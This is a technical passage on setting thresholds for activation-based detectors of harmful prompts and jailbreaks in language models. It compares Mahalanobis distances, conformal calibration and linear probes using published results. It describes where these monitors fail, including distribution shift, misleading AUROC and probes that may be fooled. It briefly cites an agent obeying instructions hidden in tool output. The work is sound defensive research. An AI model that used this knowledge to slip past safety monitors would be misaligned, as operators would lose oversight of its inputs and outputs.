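If benign activations follow a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, centering and rescaling turns each one into $D$ independent standard normal coordinates. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $D$ and variance $2D$. For $D = 4{,}096$, the standard deviation is about 90.5, and a threshold of 4,310 would flag about 1% of benign prompts. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a threshold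 of this kind to flag unusual inputs to reinforcement learning agents.

The rule fails when the covariance is estimated, because new benign prompts score too high. With 8,192 reference prompts, almost all new benign prompts exceed 4,310. Even with 100,000 reference prompts and exactly Gaussian activations, a threshold meant to flag 1% of new benign prompts would flag about a third. Shrinkage has the opposite effect because it raises the small variances, which lowers the distances. With strong shrinkage, a threshold of 4,310 could flag almost nothing.

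Heavy tails break the rule even when the covariance is exact. In the earlier example where the length of each benign offset varied by 10%, a threshold of 4,310 would flag about 40% of benign prompts. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the features of several image classifiers had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. The features of one classifier on which the Mahalanobis score works well behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Ganguly and colleagues report that the distances of 10,000 safe texts from the mean followed the theoretical curve with an $R^2$ above 0.99. But they used sentence embeddings, and $R^2$ mostly reflects the bulk of the distribution, while the threshold depends on the top 1%.

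Projecting activations to fewer dimensions reduces the error in the textbook chi-squared threshold. With 64 dimensions, the 99th percentile is about 93. With 2,000 reference prompts, that threshold would flag about 2% of new prompts with Gaussian activations, rather than the intended 1%. Heavy tails remain a problem after projection.

### Taking the threshold from benign prompts

The working procedure needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

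1. Collect benign prompts from the service's own traffic. Keep them out of the fit and out of the choice of layer and shrinkage strength.
2. Score them with the finished detector, using the same model, system prompt and chat template as the live service.
3. Read the highest-scoring ones and remove those that are actually harmful.
4. Sort the remaining scores and take the quantile that matches the false alarms the operator accepts. For a 1% rate and 1,000 prompts, flag anything above the tenth-highest score.
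5. Count the alarms on fresh traffic, and repeat the procedure when the traffic, the model, the system prompt or the chat template changes.

Step 3 matters most when harmful prompts are more common than the accepted false alarms. Suppose an operator samples 10,000 prompts from traffic in which 1 in 200 is harmful, and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score to get a 0.1% false-alarm rate. If the detector works well, the 50 harmful prompts have the 50 highest scores, so this threshold would catch only about a fifth of later harmful prompts. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that such contamination often pushes the false-alarm rate well below its target. The reviewer should remove only harmful prompts, since removing every odd-looking one would lower the threshold too far.

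Each model needs its own threshold. For the cluster-distance score of Chen and colleagues, the threshold that flags 5% of safe inputs was 18.9 on Gemma 4 26B and 2,094 on GPT-OSS 20B. A new chat template or system prompt can also shift every score, because it changes the tokens that the last token attends to. *SALLIE* (2026), a jailbreak detector that reads hidden states, sets its thresholds separately for each model, allowing at most 0.1% false alarms on validation data.

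Some operators weight the different types of error instead of fixing an error rate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) picks the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates over validation datasets. The weights are 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless prompt that resembles an attack, and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. With one dataset of each kind, flagging another 0.1% of ordinary traffic is worthwhile only if it catches at least another 1% of attacks.

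### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is the quantile rule with a small correction and a proof. For $n$ held-out benign prompts with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the conformal p-value of a new prompt is

$$p(x) = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags the prompt if $p(x)\le\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 999 calibration prompts and $\alpha = 1\%$, it flags a prompt when at most nine of them score as high.

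If the new prompt is benign and comes from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. The same argument works for any score, however badly the Gaussian fits, and for any number of calibration prompts.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. The true rate for the operator's one set can be higher or lower. With 999 calibration prompts and a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, so it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such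 as 95%, but using them means detecting somewhat fewer harmful prompts.

### How many prompts a rare false alarm needs

The precision of the estimated false alarm rate depends on how many calibration scores fall above the threshold. Sampling noise is about 30% of the rate with ten such scores and about 10% with 100. A threshold set for a 0.1% rate on 10,000 benign prompts has about ten scores above it, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.16%.

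Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the smallest number of calibration prompts that can support any threshold. The most cautious threshold is the highest calibration score. With $n$ calibration prompts, the chance that more than a share $\alpha$ of benign prompts score above it is $(1-\alpha)^n$. The second column of the table lists the smallest $n$ that keeps this chance at or below 5%.

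| False-alarm rate | Fewest prompts for 95% confidence | Prompts for ten scores above the threshold | Prompts for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

When there are more prompts than the minimum, Gao's rule takes the lowest threshold that still meets the limit with 95% confidence. For 10,000 prompts and a 0.1% limit, that is the fifth-highest score rather than the tenth-highest. Chen and colleagues use a more general bound on the sampling error, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For 10,000 prompts and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to be useful for a 0.1% limit.

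These counts assume independent prompts. Ten thousand prompts from 50 heavy users contain much less information than ten thousand from different people. For this reason, Gao counts independent tasks. One of his benchmarks for web-browsing agents had only 23 independent benign tasks for calibration, too few to support even a 10% limit, so his procedure set no threshold.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of turns checked. If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate on each turn of a benign conversation, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten turns is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. An operator who blocks whole conversations should calibrate the threshold on the highest score in each benign conversation.

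### When benign traffic differs from the calibration set

The guarantee fails if future benign prompts don't resemble the calibration prompts, and a larger calibration set doesn't help. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction collection. They then tested the detectors on four open chat models, using prompts from real users in the ToxicChat collection. One detector, MTK, which ranks each prompt's nearest benign and malicious reference prompts at every layer, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Calibrating on the same number of ToxicChat prompts gave lower false-alarm rates, so the small calibration set wasn't the cause.

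MTK's benign reference prompts included prompts from Dolly, which lowered the scores of the Dolly prompts used for calibration. A Mahalanobis detector has the same weakness if its reference and calibration prompts come from the same public collection.

With its original calibration, MTK detected 96.5% of jailbreaks on Llama 2, averaged over 12 kinds, but it also raised false alarms on 23.6% of real users' benign prompts. Calibrating on ToxicChat instead brought the false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the average detection rate on Llama 2 fell to 57.0%.

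A shift in the data can also stop the detector from blocking anything. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) calibrated an attention-based score on one collection and applied it to another. Every score in the new collection was below their 1% threshold.

False alarms can concentrate on a few kinds of benign prompt even when the overall rate is correct. Chen and colleagues grouped safe inputs to Llama 3 8B into clusters, 98 of which had at least ten safe inputs. A single 5% threshold flagged no safe inputs in 71 of those 98 clusters and more than half of them in seven. On two benign collections that were not in the reference data, the same detector flagged between 12% and 92% of inputs, depending on the model.

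An operator can detect some changes in traffic without labels. When harmful prompts are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is close to the false-alarm rate. If a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate starts flagging 3% of traffic, either the benign traffic has changed or an attack is under way. Reading a few dozen of the flagged prompts should show which.

### What an alarm means

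Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and the detector catches 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts, $R$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% lifts the share of real alarms only to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% lifts it to 47%. If only 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the original detector's alarms are real less than 1% of the time.

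Eight percent would be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a slower check by a guard model, which then has to read about 1% of the traffic, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users.

An operator who reviews logs in batches can directly limit the share of flagged prompts that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the batch's $m$ p-values and flags the prompts with the $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$. Here $q$ is the accepted share of false alarms. The p-values aren't independent because they share a calibration set, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the expected share of false alarms at or below $q$, on average over calibration sets. With $n$ calibration prompts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so flagging 100 prompts out of 100,000 at $q=50\%$ takes at least 1,999 calibration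 prompts.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless detector

When harmful prompts are rare, only thresholds with very few false alarms are usable. AUROC can be high even if detection at those thresholds is poor, because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates. Suppose 6% of benign prompts, perhaps long pieces of code, score above every harmful prompt, and the other 94% score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate under 6% misses every harmful prompt.

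In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama 2 for jailbreaks that wrap the request in a template and add an optimised suffix. At the threshold for 5% false alarms, it caught 11.4% of these prompts. When the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection rose to 100%, because their scores lay in a narrow band just below the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the four detectors that use the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average on any model, although the average AUROC reached 0.962. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, even 41.6% detection at that false-alarm rate means that only about 4% of alarms are real.

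In a smaller example from Gao, an activation monitor for an agent that may obey instructions hidden in a tool's output had an AUROC of 0.922. At its 5% threshold, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

The detection rate can overstate how much protection a filter gives, because many attack prompts would have failed anyway. Luo and colleagues disguised 100 harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 27 of them harmfully. At a nominal 5% false-alarm rate, their filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks and 4 of the 27 successful ones.

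### Turning distances into probabilities

For a distance fitted only to benign prompts, the p-value is the share of benign prompts that score at least as high, not the probability that a prompt is harmful. A harmless prompt in an unusual format can have a p-value of 0.001. Estimating the probability of harm requires some harmful prompts, to measure how often they reach the same distance.

A class-conditional fit, which has one mean for benign prompts and another for harmful ones, already includes them. With a shared covariance, the earlier formula for equally common classes gains a term for the share of harmful prompts:

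$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac12\bigl[d_b(x)^2-d_h(x)^2\bigr] + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right),$$

where $d_b$ and $d_h$ are the distances to the benign and harmful means, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi$ is the assumed share of harmful prompts. For a prompt whose squared distances differ by 10, the result depends heavily on that assumption:

| Assumed share of harmful prompts | Probability that this prompt is harmful |
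|---|---|
| 50% | 0.993 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.13 |

A detector fitted on a balanced dataset, with $\pi$ left at 50%, would therefore report near certainty for a prompt that is probably benign.

Estimation errors also distort the probability. If the inverse covariance is twice as large as it should be, as with 8,192 prompts and no shrinkage, the difference in squared distances grows from 10 to about 20, and the probability in the last row rises from 0.13 to 0.96. The usual fix is to fit $\sigma(as+b)$ by logistic regression on held-out labelled prompts, where $s$ is the score. If that set is balanced and real traffic has 1 harmful prompt in 1,000, the operator subtracts 6.9 from $b$. The same method works for a one-class distance.

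Converting scores to probabilities this way doesn't change the ranking of prompts as long as $a$ is positive, so it can't improve detection at a given false-alarm rate. It does help an operator decide how strong a response an alarm justifies. But the probabilities depend on the share of harmful prompts, which can change overnight when an attack spreads, so it is safer to set the threshold by false-alarm rate and use the probabilities to plan reviews.

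Chen and colleagues changed the ranking by fitting a separate $a$ and $b$ for each cluster of benign prompts. For calibration, they used 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% (about 540) of the inputs from the two new benign collections. False alarm rates on those collections fell from 12–92% to at most 4.1% at the 5% threshold. The calibration and test inputs came from the same collections, so the result doesn't show how the method would handle a third new one.

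A score based on the difference between two distances can miss prompts that are far from both classes. The formula can still give such a prompt a probability near 0 or 1. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a guard model, handles such inputs with a second test that marks an input as unfamiliar when the smaller of its two distances exceeds a threshold. An operator who uses both tests can set each to a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 1%.

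## Measured detection rates beside linear probes

A linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples catches far more harmful prompts than a Gaussian fitted to benign examples alone. When both methods use the same labels, they perform about equally well, and which one does better depends on the model and the test sets.

### A one-class distance and a supervised probe

Chen and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with linear probes on six open models, using activations from one mid-to-late layer of each. Their reference data were about 206,000 safe examples per model, made up of mathematics, code, exam questions, everyday instructions, the safe parts of two harm benchmarks, and the model's own refusals of attacks. They fitted the one-class methods to 80% of these examples and used the rest to measure false alarms. The harmful data, about 314,000 examples per model, came from BeaverTails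 (requests for harmful content), ToxiGen (hateful language) and HarmBench (eight kinds of attack). The table shows averages over these three sources, with detection rates measured at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, probe | Detection, Mahalanobis | Detection, probe | Detection, probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
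| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.972 | 40.9% | 90.5% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.993 | 45.8% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.843 | 0.990 | 42.1% | 94.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.983 | 64.1% | 94.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.982 | 26.4% | 87.6% | 68.8% |

The probe in the main comparison uses the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, while the Mahalanobis detector uses the raw activations. The last column gives a closer comparison, with a probe on the same raw activations from a single run per model. With this probe, the gap in detection on Gemma 4 falls from 30 points to 11, but on GPT-OSS the probe still leads by 49 points.

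The gap likely arises because a one-class fit contains no information about the direction in which harmful examples lie. A shortage of reference data can't explain it, since with about 165,000 reference examples and at most 4,096 dimensions, the inverse covariance is only about 3% too large. Of the five ridge constants that Chen and colleagues tried, the smallest gave the best AUROC on every model, so the detector gained nothing from extra regularisation. Choosing the ridge constant by AUROC requires some harmful examples, so the one-class results may be slightly optimistic.

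The activations behind these figures come from the last token of the model's response. By then the model has already refused or complied, and the safe class includes refusals of HarmBench attacks, so both methods may partly be detecting compliance. A detector that uses only the prompt lacks this information and would probably do worse.

### Did the covariance include harmful examples?

According to the paper's appendix, the Mahalanobis mean comes from safe samples and the covariance from "the full training pool". If that pool contained harmful examples, this wouldn't be a one-class fit. Other parts of the paper suggest that the pool contained only safe examples, because they describe estimating the covariance from the safe 80% and list the harmful parts of the three benchmarks as evaluation data only.

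A calculation points the same way. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the pool is harmful, and the harmful examples have the same covariance $\Sigma$ as the safe ones but a mean shifted by $\delta$. The covariance of the pool is then

$$\Sigma_{\text{pool}} = \Sigma + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta\delta^\top,$$

and the squared distance from the safe mean to the harmful mean falls from $m=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ to

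$$\frac{m}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m}.$$

If half the pool is harmful, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, computed with the pool's covariance, can't exceed 4, however far apart the classes lie. In the earlier example with a shift of one standard deviation in each of 400 directions, the squared distance drops from $m = 400$ to 3.96. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would go from catching 97% of harmful prompts to catching about 1%.

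A fit that included harmful examples could hardly reach an AUROC of 0.9 unless the harmful examples were also much more spread out than the safe ones, so the published figures probably come from safe data alone. If some harmful examples did get into the fitting data, a fit to safe data alone should do better than the table shows.

### What sparse features gain over the plain distance

The cluster-distance detector of Chen and colleagues had a slightly higher AUROC than the single Gaussian on five of the six models, but it doesn't catch more at a 5% false-alarm rate on average. Averages over the five larger models are:

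| Method | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 47.7% |
| Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariances | 0.903 | 60.7% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster, common sparse features | 0.904 | 47.2% |
| Reconstruction error, features learned per cluster | 0.909 | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on sparse features | 0.986 | 94.3% |

The cluster distance's results varied widely between models, which its average does not show. Its detection rate was 22 points higher than the Mahalanobis distance's on Ministral and 38 points lower on Gemma 4.

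A second, better-performing version of the method learns a separate subset of features for each cluster of safe examples. On four of the six models, it also trains a small correction to the autoencoder for each cluster. The alarm score is the error left after rebuilding the activation from the chosen features. This version's detection rate was 0.1 to 29.8 points higher than the Mahalanobis distance's across all six models.

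The Gaussian mixture gets nearly the same average without sparse features. It uses standardised raw activations and 10 to 100 components, depending on the model. It trains in 5 to 20 minutes, compared with about an hour for the second version. Using several clusters and simpler covariances therefore seems to provide much of the gain over a single Gaussian.

Restricting the cluster distance to the most common features raised the AUROC by 0.119 on GPT-OSS and 0.090 on Gemma 4, the two largest models, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the others. Harmful and safe examples in the same cluster activate almost the same features, with a median overlap of at least 0.94 on every model. The detector therefore responds to how strongly the features activate, and a score based only on which features are active would miss most of the signal.

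Chen and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis distance within each cluster, on the same selected features. It did worse than the simple distance on four of the five larger models. On Qwen3 8B, its AUROC was 0.770, compared with 0.915 for the simple distance. Each cluster had only a few tens of examples per feature, which makes a separate covariance hard to estimate, and the method usually needed the strongest regularisation they tried.

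### Adding 1% of labelled data

Calibrating each cluster separately also changes the comparison with the probe. When the test pool included the two unfamiliar benign collections, the uncalibrated cluster-distance detector had an AUROC between 0.265 and 0.750, so on some models it often ranked unfamiliar harmless examples above harmful ones. Calibrating each cluster with 1% of the labelled data raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986.

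The version with learned features scored 0.976 to 0.990, beating the supervised probe's 0.953 to 0.981 on all six models. At a 5% false alarm rate on familiar safe data, it caught 84% to 98% of harmful examples, compared with 80% to 95% for the probe. The probe caught more only on GPT-OSS, by about one percentage point.

Calibration used about 3,100 labelled harmful examples (one percent) and half of the in-distribution safe inputs, which is enough data to train a class-conditional detector from scratch. With about ten labelled examples of each new kind, the calibrated cluster distance reached an AUROC of only 0.730 to 0.892.

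Chen and colleagues give no calibrated result for the Mahalanobis distance, which has no clusters to calibrate separately. The most similar method in their results is the Gaussian mixture, which scored 0.901 to 0.985 after calibration and beat the probe only on GPT-OSS.

### One Gaussian per class and logistic regression

Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave the Gaussian and its competitors the same labelled prompts from WildGuardMix. They compared a two-class Gaussian on last-layer activations with four standard classifiers, using F1 averaged over the eight test sets:

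| Model | Gaussian, shared covariance | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.25 | 84.51 | 85.44 | 84.31 | 86.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.18 | 84.32 | 83.93 | 82.09 | 82.15 |
| OLMo2 7B | 89.44 | 86.82 | 87.24 | 87.63 | 89.37 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.36 | 84.36 | 84.02 | 82.69 | 84.47 |

The Gaussian classifier beat logistic regression by 1.7, 2.6 and 1.0 points on three models and trailed it by 0.1 points on Mistral. With a shared covariance, the Gaussian classifier is also linear, so it differs from logistic regression only in how it chooses the direction and offset.

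The paper also gives results for each test set, but it names the baselines inconsistently. One appendix table credits the logistic regression's figures to a method by Ayub and Majumdar, and another credits them to a method by Abdelnabi and colleagues. The logistic regression's rows can be identified from the four averages. The differences below are the Gaussian's F1 minus the logistic regression's, so a positive number means the Gaussian did better.

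| Test set | Harmful share | Llama | Mistral | OLMo2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 65% | −2.1 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 |
| HarmBench | 100% | +4.0 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 31% | +5.0 | +4.2 | +6.3 | +4.7 |
| Simple Safety Tests | 100% | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 13% | +5.2 | −0.7 | +9.5 | +6.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 90% | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
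| XSTest | 44% | +4.2 | −3.1 | +3.4 | +3.5 |

On WildGuardMix, which supplied the training data, logistic regression did slightly better than the Gaussian on three of the four models. It also did at least as well on WildJailbreak, whose test prompts are all adversarial. The Gaussian's largest gains over logistic regression were on OpenAI's moderation set and ToxicChat, where most prompts are safe.

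HarmBench has no safe prompts, so its F1 converts directly into a detection rate. Of its 239 harmful prompts, the Gaussian detected 235 on Llama, 234 on Mistral, 231 on OLMo2 and 238 on Qwen3. Logistic regression detected 217, 229, 223 and 236, respectively. It could match the Gaussian's counts with a lower threshold, but would then raise more false alarms.

### WildJailbreak and the categories it misses

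The full multi-layer detector of Chrabąszcz and colleagues scored 94.69 on WildJailbreak with Llama, 93.65 with Mistral, 97.55 with OLMo2 and 92.00 with Qwen3. Flagging every prompt would score 95.0, so the detector beat that baseline only with OLMo2. Among guard models, WildGuard scored 97.10 and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.83.

The F1 scores set a lower limit on the share of jailbreaks detected. To score 94.69 on Llama, a detector with no false alarms would need to catch 90% of the 2,000 jailbreaks, and one with false alarms would need to catch more. The same calculation gives minimums of 88% for Mistral, 95% for OLMo2 and 85% for Qwen3. Llama's score is also compatible with catching 99% of the jailbreaks and flagging all 210 benign prompts.

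Results on ordinary benign prompts are more reassuring. Across seven collections, including school mathematics, programming tasks and trivia, the full detector flagged an average of 0.7% to 1.1% of prompts, depending on the model. It flagged 1.5% to 3.9% of Alpaca's everyday instructions. Some of these collections are much easier than live traffic, which includes harmless questions about drugs, weapons and crime.

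Chrabąszcz and colleagues also counted the WildGuardMix test prompts that the detector misclassified on all four models. The worst categories were:

| Category | Misclassified on all four models |
|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | 23.7% |
| Other harms | 20.4% |
| Sexual content | 19.2% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 16.7% |
| Private information about individuals | 14.8% |
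| Copyright violations | 12.9% |

Every prompt about cyberattacks, violence or hate speech was caught by at least one of the four detectors. A single detector may still have missed some of them, because the table counts only prompts that all four missed. Its percentages are therefore lower limits on each detector's miss rate. The test set has 754 harmful prompts in 14 categories, an average of about 54 each, so one prompt can change a category's percentage by about two points.

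Some of the errors may reflect labels that human reviewers could easily disagree about. One prompt labelled as sexual content asks for a guide, in coded words, to help a robot babysitter talk to a 15-year-old about sex and consent. Another, labelled as discrimination, asks for arguments for limiting free speech among quarrelling constellations.

This pattern is somewhat reassuring for an operator who worries mostly about weapons or hacking. An operator who must enforce rules on discrimination or privacy should test those categories separately, since an average F1 doesn't show which categories are weak.

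### Class means, nearest neighbours and linear boundaries

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared three ways to score the activation at a prompt's last token, using labelled safe and harmful prompts:

- The centroid score is the difference between the Euclidean distances to the two class means.
- The nearest-neighbour score compares the average cosine distance to the eight nearest safe prompts with that to the eight nearest harmful ones.
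- The linear boundary is a logistic regression on standardised coordinates.

They computed each score at every layer, which gives three curves per prompt. They then described each curve by 13 numbers, such as its final value, its lowest value and the share of layers on the harmful side, and fed them to a final logistic regression. The numbers that describe position relative to the boundary reached an AUROC of 0.954 on their own, compared with 0.955 for all 39 numbers and 0.900 for those that describe drift towards the harmful side between layers.

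The centroid score is a two-class Mahalanobis detector with full shrinkage, so its results show how well class means work without a covariance. Sim and Park tested nine instruction-tuned models, from about 1 to 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. In a second test, they left out one benchmark at a time and trained on the other six. They also separately analyzed the three benchmarks they had marked as hard before the comparison (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF). The last column below gives the detection rate on those three at a 5% false alarm rate.

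| Score | AUROC, same benchmarks | AUROC, benchmark left out | AUROC, hard benchmark left out | Detection, hard benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.942 | 0.874 | 0.789 | 20.2% |
| Linear boundary | 0.950 | 0.882 | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three | 0.955 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 29.1% |

On familiar benchmarks, the linear boundary beat the centroid by 0.067. On the hard benchmarks missing from training, the centroid was the best of the three, beating the linear boundary by only 0.012. Even the centroid caught fewer than two in five harmful prompts there.

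To explain the reversal, Sim and Park measured the gap between the average safe and harmful scores, divided by the spread within each class. In the runs that left out a hard benchmark, this gap fell from 2.80 on the training benchmarks to 0.85 on the omitted one for the linear boundary, and from 1.05 to 0.96 for the centroid. The linear boundary had fitted differences between the classes that were specific to the training mixture.

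The centroid's advantage doesn't hold for every kind of prompt. When WildJailbreak was missing from training, a multi-layer detector that projects activations onto the difference of class means had an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.965 for the same construction with linear boundaries.

Sim and Park didn't test a Mahalanobis version of the centroid score. In experiments by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, using the covariance raised F1 by 6 to 10 points over plain distance, so it would probably improve the score on familiar benchmarks. It's less clear that the score would stay as stable, because a covariance estimated from the training mixture is also specific to that mixture.

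### Probes in the laboratories' own tests

Companies that run their own models compare a probe with the separate classifier it could replace. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. The study tested cheaper options on prompts that seek information about biological weapons.

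The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from people paid or invited to attack earlier classifiers, all of which had drawn a harmful answer. The comparison included separate classifiers built from smaller models of the same family, which used about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much compute as the main model.

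Their measure, log-space AUROC, averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A detector that catches nothing below a 1% false-alarm rate and everything above it has an ordinary AUROC of 0.99, but a log-space AUROC of 0.5 when scaled to run from 0 to 1.

The best linear probes performed between the classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe without added text uses about 0.1%, but this figure is illustrative because they could not publish the model's architecture. Retraining only the last layer of the full-size model worked about as well as the classifier that used 25% of the main model's compute.

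How a probe combines the tokens mattered a great deal. A probe that scores the average activation of the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous lines disappear in a long text. Better results came from scoring each token and keeping a moving average,

$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score between 0 and 1. The alarm score is the highest value of $e_t$ in the prompt. If 996 tokens score 0.01 and four consecutive ones score 0.99, the moving average climbs to 0.93, while the averaging probe stays at about 0.01.

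Cunningham and colleagues then used the probe to choose which prompts to send to a full-size classifier. On harmless traffic, the total compute is the probe's compute plus the classifier's compute multiplied by the fraction of prompts sent to it. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the classifier and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 5.1% of what the classifier would use on all of them. In their tests, this reduced compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance.

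The attackers worked against different models and didn't know about these detectors, so none of the attacks targeted the probes. A probe may be easier to fool than a separate classifier because it depends on the internal state of the model under attack, and the same concern applies to a Mahalanobis detector. The study didn't test a Mahalanobis detector, so its results only indicate the standard that one would have to meet.

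That standard concerns rare false alarms, but the comparisons of Gaussian detectors with linear probes report F1, AUROC or the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate, none of which shows how a detector would perform at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

### Why the comparisons disagree

The largest difference comes from the labels. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a probe trained on harmful examples had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.23 higher than a Gaussian fitted without them. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, the gap disappeared. The Gaussian model itself therefore seems to hurt detection much less than the lack of harmful examples does.

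A comparison can also favour one method when the two use different layers. The full detector of Chrabąszcz and colleagues beat logistic regression by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Mistral, but it used several layers and the regression used one. At the last layer alone, the Gaussian led by 1.7 points on Llama and trailed slightly on Mistral. Combining layers helps linear probes too. Sim and Park found that summing linear scores from every layer raised the AUROC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.954, and detection at 5% false alarms from 68.6% to 74.7%. A fair test would combine the same layers in the same way for both methods.

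The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues ran their cluster-distance detector on eight layers of Llama 3 8B, its AUROC on HarmBench attacks ranged from 0.785 to 0.956. It rose from 0.799 at layer 24 to 0.956 at layer 25, perhaps partly because they had tuned the other settings at layer 25.

The penalty on a probe's weights is another source of disagreement. Logistic regression usually adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to its training loss to keep the weights small. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights are close to zero and the probe gives every prompt nearly the same probability, the harmful share $\pi$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero then gives

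$$w \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\pi)\,z_i = \frac{N\pi(1-\pi)}{\lambda}\,(\bar z_h-\bar z_b),$$

where $z_i$ are the standardised activations, $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and $\bar z_h$ and $\bar z_b$ are the class means. The probe's direction becomes the difference between the means, with each coordinate scaled by its variance. This is the two-class Gaussian detector with a diagonal covariance.

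A strongly penalised probe and a strongly shrunk Gaussian are therefore nearly the same detector. Sim and Park used one fixed, fairly weak penalty for their linear boundaries, and a stronger one might have kept more of the separation on the missing benchmarks. When comparing the two methods, if either the Gaussian's shrinkage or the probe's penalty is tuned, the other should be too.

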